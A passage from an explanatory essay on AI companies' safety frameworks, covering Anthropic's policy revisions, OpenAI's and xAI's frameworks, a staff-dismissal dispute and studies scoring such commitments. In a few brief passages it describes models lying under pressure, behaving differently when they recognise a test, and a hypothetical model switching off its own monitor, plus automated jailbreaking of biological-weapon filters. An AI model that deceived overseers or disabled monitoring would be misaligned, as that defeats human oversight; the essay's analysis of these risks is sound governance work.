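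Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, in February 2026, and replaced it with two lists. The first contains measures that Anthropic plans to carry out whatever others do. The second is more demanding, and Anthropic recommends it to the whole industry but won't commit to following it alone. Anthropic also added the public roadmap and the Risk Reports, and promised to delay only in the two competitive situations described earlier. Under the new text, a company in Heron 2's position could continue after publishing its analysis, admitting where its safeguards fell short of the industry list, and explaining why the benefits justified the risk.

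Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. The first was that its thresholds had turned out to be much vaguer in practice than it expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but stronger models were available before the trial finished. The second reason was that governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. The third was that some of the higher requirements might be impossible for one company to meet. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that RAND's security level 5, protection against the most capable states, is "currently not possible".

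Anthropic considered defining the higher safety levels so that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Rejecting this option was more honest than keeping a strict-sounding promise with weak definitions. The company could also have kept the promise and accepted that it might one day have to stop. The three reasons explain why stopping had become more likely and would be harder to justify to others, but they don't show that stopping would be wrong. Anthropic relies on the argument about careless rivals to show that.

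### Nine versions

The table is based on Anthropic's own log of changes. The last column is an assessment of each change as a whole.

| Version | Date | Main changes | Effect on Anthropic's duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First policy | |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | General requirements replace many detailed tests and controls; new threshold for AI research | Mostly looser |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes with moderate resources; research threshold split in two; no more duty to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Mixed |
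| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Unconditional promise to hold back removed; roadmap, Risk Reports and competitor commitments added | Looser on stopping, stricter on publishing |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Research threshold clarified; company states that it may pause at any time | Little change |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Stricter |
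| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Threshold for novel weapons and rules for reports on single models revised | Unclear |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Research threshold narrowed; fewer staff must receive complete reports; redactions must be disclosed | Mixed |

Some recent edits clarified wording that readers had found ambiguous. The February text described a doubling of AI progress in a way that could also have meant a doubling of researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 specifies progress. Suppose a company normally triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its methods each year, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily produce a gain close to that.

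In version 3.1, Anthropic also made explicit that it may pause even when the policy doesn't require it. It could already do so, and the change doesn't commit the company to anything outsiders could hold it to.

The change in version 3.2 is more substantial because Anthropic's management can no longer choose outside reviewers without the Trust's approval. The Trust didn't get the same power over the policy itself. The clause on amendments has barely changed since *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quoted it in 2024. The chief executive and the officer propose changes, the board approves them, and the Trust gives its opinion. That opinion probably carries weight because the Trust elects most of the board, but the Trust would have to replace directors to stop a change they wanted.

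Version 3.4 reduced the number of people who can compare the public report with the full one. Previously, all staff with ordinary clearance received the unredacted text. Now at least 200 must receive it, and the rest get a lightly redacted copy. Anthropic says it made the change because the company is growing and some of the material is very sensitive, which is reasonable. A group of 200 is still large enough to include people who would object to a misleading summary.

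The timing of version 2.2 is harder to excuse, because Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the same month that it first put the standard into effect. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people reaching a model without safeguards, that a jailbreak was more likely than theft to give them that access, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. This argument was reasonable on its own terms, but Anthropic could have made it a year earlier. A company that narrows a requirement just as it takes effect will have trouble persuading anyone that the timing was a coincidence, even if it was.

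### Two kinds of competitor condition

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced a condition that works in the opposite direction from Anthropic's. It allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk in the world has changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

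The last requirement limits how far standards can fall. If Heron's developer and OpenAI both had this clause and a third company released a dangerous model with almost no protection, both could loosen their rules, but each would have to keep stricter standards than the third company, so they could not keep undercutting each other. That limit may still be very low, since it depends on the least careful company with a dangerous model.

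The two policies also treat uncertainty differently, and OpenAI's clause is stricter on this point. OpenAI starts with a duty to have adequate safeguards and may relax it if it can establish that a rival has been careless, so the duty remains when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic has a duty to hold back only if it has good evidence that it has a clear lead or that its rivals are all careful. It acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies, and evidence about competitors' unreleased models is nearly always unclear.

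Anthropic's conditions also leave out what is probably the most common situation, in which several companies have similar models and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic is then not well ahead, and its competitors can't all make a convincing case. Neither condition is met, so Anthropic need not delay even if it decides that it has a "highly capable" model or will have one imminently. The gap matters because Anthropic found in November that it had met the research threshold, which brings it closer to the models that its commitments cover. However, the policy applies the "highly capable" label to a model that crosses the threshold, and the finding was based on the pace of research.

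### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

When OpenAI announced the rewrite of its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, most of the text dated from December 2023, as Constantin reported. The text had proved outdated when Astra came close to the Critical level for hacking and again with the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI had apparently not published a new version by early December, so it had spent more than three months under rules it had publicly called out of date. The new version may also require changes to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the May 2026 document on legal requirements, which has its own update and approval process.

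The delay has some merit. If OpenAI had replaced its hacking levels in August, just before it rated its first Critical model, critics would reasonably have suspected it of fitting the rule to the model. Instead it applied the old level and accepted the stricter requirements that came with it. But the delay also means that many of its newer practices, such as compulsory monitoring, are still not part of the framework.

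### Whether promises like these are empty

A promise to delay a release matters most when the delay would cost the developer money. Suppose the framework requires Heron's developer to delay a release by six months, and a rival is about to launch. Within three days, the executives could propose a narrower threshold, the board could approve it, and the company could release the model without breaking any rule. Critics argue that if the people who lose money from a promise can cancel it just before it binds them, the promise only describes what the company already wanted to do. A competitor condition makes the delay even easier to avoid, because the company doesn't have to amend the framework.

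Vague wording can have the same effect without an amendment. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the 2025 version clearer than its predecessor, but concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards say little about how sure the company must be that the safeguards work.

Companies reply, first, that fixed rules become outdated. Anthropic's first policy named particular tasks for testing whether a model could work on its own. By 2024 the company had better tests and used them, then acknowledged that the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. Following the original text strictly would have meant using a worse test, and because tests change every few months, fixed rules would often create this problem.

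The other reply is that a lone pause hands the lead to less careful developers. Whether it does depends on some quantities that companies rarely discuss. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a catastrophe is 2% if Heron's developer leads with its present safeguards, 1% if it leads after pausing to improve them, and 6% if its rival leads. Let q be the probability that the pause costs it the lead. The chance of a catastrophe after a pause is then

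(1 − q) × 1% + q × 6% = 1% + 5q%.

This is below 2% only if q is less than one fifth. If the rival is only somewhat careless, with a 3% chance if it leads, the pause is worthwhile for any q below one half. So the argument holds only when rivals are both close behind and much more dangerous.

The calculation favours the company in one respect, because it assumes that only the leader's model can cause a catastrophe. A second dangerous model would add its own risk, which a pause would remove. The company also estimates q and its rivals' carelessness itself, and it earns more if both estimates are high. That is a good reason to give the decision to people who don't gain from a release, as Anthropic partly does by requiring the Trust's consent.

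*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, chiefly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Amodei adds that the company would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. Yet Eadicicco reported that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November, which complicates the company's argument by showing that a single company can hold something back. A pause in releases is easier to bear than a pause in development, because the company loses revenue but can keep building stronger models and may lose little of its technical lead.

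Amodei also describes one way voluntary practices can spread. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in adopting it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks within months of Anthropic's. But if companies copy each other's stricter rules for fear of losing staff, they may also copy a competitor that loosens its rules, especially if doing so saves money.

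Calling these promises empty overstates the problem. OpenAI's Critical level had real consequences for Astra, including paused training. Some of Anthropic's remaining duties are specific enough that the company could clearly break them, such as the duty to get the Trust's consent for a case that rests on rivals' risks. The criticism is strongest against promises to stop, because companies have weakened them as the conditions for stopping came closer to being met.

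A waiting period would address much of the concern about companies changing their own rules. Anthropic only has to publish a new version of its framework on or before the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice. A company could instead apply stricter rules at once and looser ones only after 90 days, or only to models whose training has not yet begun. It could then no longer loosen a threshold to suit a model awaiting release. It could still replace a bad test quickly, as long as the new test was at least as demanding.

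### Reporting a breach

Outsiders can read a change log, but usually only staff can tell whether the company is following the current text. At Anthropic, an employee's report about the Responsible Scaling Officer's conduct must go to at least one board member. The company must investigate reports promptly, correct any confirmed breach and document its findings. The board receives a quarterly summary of all reports, including those that did not lead to a confirmed breach. Anthropic must promptly tell the board about any confirmed breach involving a material safety risk, and "may" then tell the public.

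Anthropic also promises to protect people from retaliation if they report a concern. It says it will not use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of the company, to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. It released a revised reporting policy internally in February 2026 and published it in March. The revision added more reporting channels and an informal way to ask whether something might be a breach. The informal option is useful because an employee who is unsure what a vague clause means may be reluctant to accuse a colleague formally.

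The policy has a narrow scope. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in AI, examined an earlier version and noted that it covered only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Other misconduct fell under policies that Anthropic had not published. The reporting channel seemed to be open to employees, research partners and organisations that test Anthropic's models. The narrow scope matters more as the framework becomes more flexible, because an engineer who thinks a release is dangerous can report a breach only if a rule forbids the release.

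Under OpenAI's framework, any employee can also report concerns about violations, and the company promises to investigate them. A dispute in the autumn of 2026 tested how safe its staff feel raising concerns.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

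OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) includes a statement from the company that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but the company did not disclose the details. It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports a later statement in which the company insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

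The researchers give a different account, and each describes a different reason for the dismissals. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang says the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that the IT department never removed it, although she had asked it to when she no longer needed the access. Balesni believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

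In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups on 8 October, the three denied leaking concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor Astra, which the press had reported in September. They also denied any impropriety in their dealings with METR and described how Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving outside assessors less access, and that colleagues had become afraid to speak. METR published its findings on OpenAI's internal monitoring two weeks later.

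It isn't clear from the public evidence who is right. OpenAI may have good reasons for withholding personnel details, and a company with valuable secrets needs rules about who sees them. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a rule on confidential information while doing safety work in good faith. Whatever the truth, if colleagues can't tell why a person who worked closely with an outside assessor lost their job, the cautious course for them is to tell assessors less.

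A policy like Anthropic's might not have helped, because it protects people who report a suspected breach of the framework, and Korbak describes routine conversations with an assessor the company had invited. To cover such cases, a company could give staff written rules on what they may share with outside assessors, and require a board member to review the dismissal of anyone who deals with those assessors before it takes effect. The board member could then confirm publicly that the reasons were unrelated to safety work, without disclosing them.

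## Whether the written promises can be measured

Outsiders need definite rules even more than employees do, because they see less of what the company does.

### Six elements of a measurable commitment

To tell whether a company kept a promise, an outsider needs to know who acts, what triggers the action, what that person does, by when, what evidence they produce, and who checks it. Heron 2's developer could cover all six by promising that if outside testers get past the biological filters once in 3,000 attempts, the head of safety will hold back the release until the filters block every attempt in a new round of 3,000. The company would publish the number of attempts and successes within 14 days of each round, and a testing organisation chosen by the board would confirm them.

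A written promise is easier to measure if it comes with a deadline, published counts and an independent checker. Without a deadline, the company can always say it hasn't finished yet. Without published counts, outsiders have to take its word for the result, and without a checker, the company assesses its own work.

But a promise can be measurable without being strict. The developer could promise to test Heron 2 every Tuesday and then ignore the results, and anyone could still confirm from the test dates that it had kept the promise.

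### Three real clauses

The first clause is vague. SpaceXAI promises to go ahead with a model only if its risks "are determined to be acceptable" (xAI, 2026). This wording is from the version of its framework that took effect on 30 June 2026, which still uses the company's former name, xAI.

The second applies only if Anthropic determines that its models could significantly help capable groups, such as expert teams with moderate resources, to make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. In its public roadmap of safety goals, Anthropic (2026) says it would then cover a wider set of uses with protections at least as strong as those it now has for known weapons. It would also identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and share recommendations with policy leaders.

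The third has a deadline of 1 January 2027. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of building an internal method of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological filters. The method had to match or exceed the combined abilities of everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders who find such flaws.

The table gives one point for each element that is present and half a point for each that is partly there.

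| | Vague (xAI) | Conditional (Anthropic) | Dated (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Partly: the company, but no named person | Partly: the company, but no named person | Partly: the company, but no named person |
| Trigger | No: "acceptable" has no definition | Partly: a described ability, once Anthropic decides a model has it | Yes: the goal applies without one |
| Action | Yes: hold the model back | Partly: extend known protections to unspecified uses | Yes: match or beat the bounty participants |
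| Deadline | Yes: before going ahead | No | Yes: 1 January 2027 |
| Evidence | Partly: internal records | Partly: recommendations for policy leaders | Partly: a report, with no promise to publish it |
| Checker | No | No | No: Anthropic judges the result |
| Score out of 6 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The totals are a poor guide to the first two clauses because the elements are not interchangeable. A promise to stop is worth very little if nobody can say what would trigger it. xAI's clause scores higher than Anthropic's conditional one mainly because "before release" refers to an event and so counts as a deadline. But xAI could release almost any model and keep its promise, as long as somebody at the company had called the risk acceptable. Anthropic's clause at least describes an ability that outsiders could look for.

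One weakness of the conditional clause is that Anthropic decides when the condition holds. If Anthropic never announces that a model has reached this level, outsiders can't tell whether its models are still below it or the company has been slow to recognise how strong they are.

### The red-teaming goal

Anthropic reported that it completed the dated goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Its *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of goals it has finished or changed, includes the original wording alongside the result, so readers can compare the two.

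The company built an automated system that attacks its filters and compared the system's best attacks with submissions to the bug bounties it had run between 20 April and 11 September. The comparison used eight bounty questions and three generations of the classifiers that guard against biological weapons, which makes 24 pairs. The system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and equalled it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the human participants had weeks or months.

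Luck is an unlikely explanation. The 24 results aren't independent, because a system that wins on a question against one classifier will probably win on the same question against the next. But even if each question counts only once, a system no better than the best humans would have a one in 256 chance, or (1/2)<sup>8</sup>, of winning on all eight.

Whether the result meets the goal is less certain. The goal covered chemical and biological weapons, but the reported comparison covered only biological ones. The comparison also set the system against the best submission for each question, while the goal referred to what all the participants could do together. The engineers who repair the filters would probably prefer, for example, 40 different jailbreaks found by 200 people to one excellent jailbreak found by the system.

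Anthropic settled these questions itself. It wrote that "we judge these findings to be more substantial in aggregate", which was the test it had set, and said it planned to publish more detail later. Its judgement may well be right, and the figures are much better evidence than an announcement alone. But an outsider would need the submissions, the system's output and the rules for comparing them to reach an independent view. Anthropic could have asked a few bounty participants to compare the jailbreaks without knowing which came from the system.

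### The other roadmap goals

Anthropic's archive also shows what happens to dated goals that go less smoothly.

| Goal | First target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; Anthropic then decided not to set a follow-up goal |
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
| First phase of a mock high-security research environment | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
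| Prototype that ties a model's output to a particular set of weights | 30 September 2026 | Built |
| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | On 8 July Anthropic counted its Advanced AI Framework as meeting the goal |
| Oversight of whether Claude follows its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October |
| Internal red-teaming | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |

In the second-to-last goal, Anthropic promised to "thoroughly red-team" its arguments that its models are aligned, partly by testing its methods on models it had deliberately misaligned. When it retired the goal, it admitted that it had done less of this than it intended. It had also promised to check a representative sample of its training data for serious conflicts with the constitution. It ran the check, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running it routinely. That may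 be a sensible use of staff time, although a few samples would probably also come back clean if the problems existed but were rare.

Readers know all this because Anthropic volunteered it, and the company deserves some credit for that. Because the goal was worded as "thoroughly", Anthropic could have declared it complete, and hardly anyone outside the company could have disputed the claim. A promise with a number in it, such as testing at least ten misaligned models, would have depended less on the company's candour.

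Anthropic describes its roadmap as "subject to change" and says only that it will "strive to avoid" making its goals less ambitious because it can't achieve them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* quotes the company's view that failing to meet its goals would "reflect poorly" on it.

Some of the open goals are easy to check but hard to fail. Anthropic has promised to publish either a policy proposal on the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to by 15 January 2027, so it could break the promise only by publishing neither. A larger goal, due in July 2027, is to achieve a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements, and readers may disagree about whether 60% counts as a strong majority.

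A more serious objection is that the dated goals cover safety projects and policy papers, while outsiders worry most about decisions to release a model. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that the company now has "almost no meaningful commitments at all around decisions about model releases". He says Anthropic promises to make a good argument and also decides what counts as one. This goes slightly too far, because the Trust can veto some Risk Reports. But he is right that Anthropic has been most precise where breaking a promise would hurt it least. Delaying a red-teaming system is awkward but doesn't lose revenue the way delaying a model does.

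### Precise numbers that measure the wrong thing

Release decisions can have numerical limits. Under an earlier SpaceXAI framework from August 2025, a model could be deployed only if it answered fewer than one in 20 "restricted" questions about biology and chemistry and its dishonesty rate on the MASK test was below one in two (xAI, 2025).

MASK measures whether a model lies under pressure. Testers ask it a question neutrally to find out what it believes, ask again in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, and compare the answers. The limit was definite and the test was public, so an outsider with access to the model could check in an afternoon whether it met the limit.

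xAI used this limit for loss of control, the danger that people can no longer direct a model or shut it down, but a test of honesty can be a poor measure of that danger. Suppose Heron 2 is writing software for the company, switches off the program that monitors it, and truthfully admits this when asked. It would do well on the test despite being out of control. A harmless chatbot that exaggerates the merits of a vacuum cleaner because a shop told it to might do badly.

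*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post from September 2025, makes the same objection more bluntly, stating that "MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". That overstates the case a little, because a model that lies to the people overseeing it is harder to control. But a limit of one in two would allow a model to lie 49 times in 100, and xAI set the same limit whether the model could only chat or could run a company's servers. xAI also warned in the framework that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

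The limit on restricted questions measured the danger more directly, but an average doesn't show which questions a model answered. Suppose the answers to five of a test's 200 questions would supply the missing steps for a weapon. A model that answers only those five has an answer rate of 2.5%, half the permitted maximum. xAI had developed the questions with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, for internal use, so outsiders couldn't see whether some were more dangerous than others. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), published on the same day as the framework, stated that the company was following it. The critic pointed out that xAI had not said whether it met the limit on restricted questions.

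A limit can also stay the same while the test behind it changes. xAI (2025) kept both numbers in a revision dated 30 December. By the following April, the company was measuring deception on "a modified version" of MASK, according to its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026). A score of 40% on an altered test may be better or worse than 40% on the original. xAI also says it used another AI model to detect bad behaviour during training and reduce the reward for it, partly in situations designed to provoke it. This is a reasonable way to make a model more honest, but if the training situations resemble the test, the score can improve more than the model's behaviour elsewhere.

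By 30 June 2026, xAI had removed both numerical thresholds, although earlier versions had included a plan to add thresholds based on other tests. The new text is better in some respects. xAI now covers harmful manipulation as well as the older risks, requires a full assessment at least once a year, and tells reviewers to consider the probability and severity of harm and the results of attacks by human experts. The decision then rests on "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", which is probably how a careful person would decide, but nobody outside xAI can tell what result would have stopped a release.

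xAI could have kept a number and chosen a better test. For loss of control, it might have limited how often a model tries to get round its monitoring during realistic programming work, with a stricter limit for models that have wider access. Such a test would be harder to build than a set of questions, and models might still recognise it, but a bad score would at least be a reason to worry about the danger in question.

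### Scoring twelve frameworks

Researchers have tried to measure whole frameworks as well as single clauses. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit. The researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how to manage AI risks. They scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

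The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them (with safeguards, for instance) and governing the whole process. Each group counts for a quarter of the total score. Within a group, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important. A company gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50% if it covers the criterion moderately well, and 100% if it could hardly do better. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a firm commitment such as "we will".

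The overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI got 33%, G42 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each got 18%, xAI and NVIDIA each got 16%, Magic got 11% and Naver got 10%.

Anthropic's narrow lead depends on how the four groups are weighted. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% on them, and OpenAI scored 32%, 28%, 38% and 35%. If risk analysis counted twice as much as each of the others, OpenAI would lead by 32.2% to 31.6%. Such changes would not close the gap between these two companies and the rest.

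The researchers also scored a hypothetical framework that matched the highest score any company had achieved on each of the 65 criteria. With the usual weights, it scored 54%, three times the median. They call this score the peer ceiling.

| Group of criteria | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
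| Governing the process | 20% | 75% |

This composite is a good answer to companies that call stronger commitments impractical, because at least one competitor has already written down each commitment. The gap is widest in governance, where a company can borrow practices from banks and airlines without waiting for new science. However, 54% is probably somewhat too high. Scoring involves judgement, so some of the 780 scores are too generous, and taking the best of twelve tends to select those. No one has shown that a single company could adopt all the best parts together, though nothing obvious prevents it.

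The companies scored poorly on measurability. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and none expressed that tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. None scored above 10% on numerical standards for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. That last finding is hard to reconcile with xAI's limit of one answer in 20 on restricted questions (a refusal rate above 95%), which was numerical despite its faults.

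Some companies scored much higher on individual points than overall. Anthropic got 100% for specifying how often it would test its models, both by time and by growth in computing power. Naver, whose overall score was among the lowest, got 90% for promising tests every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. A framework can therefore contain a few promises that are easy to check and still leave out most of what matters.

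SaferAI's own staff did all the scoring. One researcher made the first assessment for three of the groups, another did so for governance, and two more reviewed everything for consistency. They published their reasoning and the relevant quotations for every score, so a company can dispute any score. They also disclosed that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Publishing the detailed reasoning gives some protection against favouritism, but an outside scorer for G42 would have been better.

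The results are already dated. The researchers assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, which the company rewrote in February 2026. They gave it 50% on pausing if safeguards fall short, the joint highest score, partly for commitments that the rewrite removed. They gave Meta the same score for a clear commitment to stop development, which Meta has since replaced. A new assessment might well rank the companies differently.

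The study also measures only whether a commitment is present. A company could score well for a definite threshold set so high that no model would ever reach it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a company with careful practices but a sparse document will score worse than it deserves.

### What OpenAI's framework requires and permits

A second study, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025), looked more closely at a single document, version 2 of OpenAI's framework, which dates from April 2025 and is still in force.

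Coggins and colleagues took their method from affordance theory, which began in psychology as a way to describe what an object lets people do. A flat plate on a door encourages people to push it, and a lock stops them from going through. The researchers graded the clauses of OpenAI's framework on a similar scale. The weakest clauses allow an action, stronger ones encourage or request it, and the strongest demand it, so that nobody can work around the requirement. They asked how each clause affects OpenAI's chief executive, its Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee.

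One analysis found that OpenAI's framework requests evaluation of a few risks and demands evaluation of none. It counted the risks using a catalogue from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that sorts more than 1,600 AI risks into 24 categories. OpenAI gave priority to evaluating risks in three categories and did some research on three others. The framework leaves the remaining 18 to the company's discretion.

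These counts make OpenAI's framework look worse than it is. The catalogue includes environmental damage, unequal performance across social groups and the rights of AI systems. OpenAI deliberately limits its framework to severe harm, so leaving these out doesn't show that the company ignores them or that its rules on weapons are weak. The finding that the framework demands nothing also follows largely from the method. Coggins and colleagues point out that the framework is materially just a PDF file, which cannot force a chief executive to run a test. By that standard, hardly any voluntary policy could demand anything.

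OpenAI's chief executive appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and controls the money for carrying out the framework. The company's leadership can reject the group's advice or "make decisions without the SAG's participation", so that the group can't block a decision by delaying its advice. This makes it hard for an outsider to check whether OpenAI followed its process, because a release with no advice from the group may also comply. In terms of the six elements, OpenAI names who acts but allows that person to skip the internal check.

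Coggins and colleagues also conclude that the framework "encourages" deploying models with a medium level of dangerous ability without extra safeguards. They point to OpenAI's removal of the labels "low" and "medium", which OpenAI said played no part in how it carried out its safety work. "Permits" would be more accurate, since OpenAI removed a label that had not triggered any action and did not add a reason to release anything.

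The six researchers, most of them at universities in Australia and the United States, did the classification themselves, without a separate panel. Their method is useful for separating "will" from "may", but it can't predict what a company will do. For example, OpenAI paused work on Astra under a framework that, on their scale, requires no action.

### The Summer 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. The index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, only one of which is safety frameworks. The other areas include tests of current models, company governance and openness with the public.

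The institute chose seven reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. They include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford. The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey of 35 questions. The reviewers then used written standards to grade the companies from A+ to F in the areas they knew best. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator within an area, and the institute averaged their grades.

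For safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) each got a D−, although neither had published a framework. The institute explains that these two grades largely reflect Chinese regulation, so the framework grades don't depend only on what companies have written.

Anthropic's version 3.3 took effect eight days before the closing date for evidence, so the reviewers could consider it, but version 3.4 and xAI's June revision came too late. xAI's D therefore applies to its earlier framework, which still had both numerical limits. The index describes xAI's thresholds as "effectively non-binding" because no procedure connected a breach to a decision about deployment. xAI had called them criteria for deployment but had not said who would act on a bad score.

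The institute recommends that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make their thresholds measurable, and that Anthropic replace its descriptions with numbers tied to risk. xAI's limit on lying shows why such numbers should be tied to risk.

### Why the grades differ, and what companies reply

| Company | Stelling and colleagues, overall score | Future of Life Institute, grade for frameworks |
|---|---|---|
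| Anthropic | 34% | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

The two assessments rank the developers in mostly the same order, but this agreement is weaker evidence because they are not fully independent. The institute took its indicators for frameworks from SaferAI and used SaferAI's evidence as a reference, though its own reviewers did the grading. If SaferAI overlooked something important, the institute may have missed it too.

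Stelling and colleagues and the institute's reviewers disagree about how Google DeepMind and Meta rank. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead because it made more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind relied more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". Both companies revised their frameworks before the institute's reviewers graded them. Those revisions may explain the different order, or the reviewers may have had different priorities. Readers cannot tell which, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential and set no fixed weights.

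The absolute scores mean even less unless the reader knows the standard behind them. The institute gave Anthropic a B−, which is worth 2.7 points out of 4.3 on its scale, or about 63%. That is nearly twice Anthropic's score from SaferAI, which was about a third. SaferAI's standard comes from industries with decades of practice, while the institute's comes from reviewers' views of what an AI company should do now.

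Companies could add evidence to the index by answering the survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, but xAI, for the first time since the index began, did not. Two of the 37 indicators are whether a company answered the survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now. A company could fairly object that its overall grade depends partly on cooperating with the institute and sharing its politics, although neither indicator counts toward the grade for frameworks.

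The usual defence of vague wording, that the science is too young for fixed numbers, holds for loss of control, where xAI's example shows how easily a company can choose a poor measure. Stelling and colleagues partly accept this defence, saying that low scores may be natural in a new field. But a company doesn't need better science to name the person who decides, set a date for publishing results or let an outsider confirm them. These are matters of governance, where the researchers found the largest gap between the typical company and the best.

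Anthropic drew a similar lesson from its own lapses in 2024. It asked for more flexibility, but also concluded that it needed a better process for tracking whether it was complying with its policy. A company can keep its choice of tests flexible and still record in advance which test it will use for the next model. On some criteria, Stelling and colleagues also give credit to companies that let outside auditors verify their practices, as a partial substitute for firm public wording.

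## Whether companies have kept their promises

A company can break a promise even when it is easy to measure, and keeping a promise doesn't necessarily make anyone safer. Suppose Heron's developer promises to encrypt its model weights by June and does so in May. If its insurer had already demanded encryption, the company would have done this without the promise. And if a thief can log in with an employee's password, the encryption adds little protection.

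A promise raises three separate questions: whether the company kept it, whether the company acted because of it, and whether those actions lowered the risk. Most published evidence concerns the first question.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023, two months before Anthropic published the first safety framework, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to attack their own models in search of flaws, protect unreleased weights, reward outsiders who report problems, and publish what their models can and can't do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. These scores are based on evidence of what the companies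 did, unlike scores given to the text of safety frameworks.

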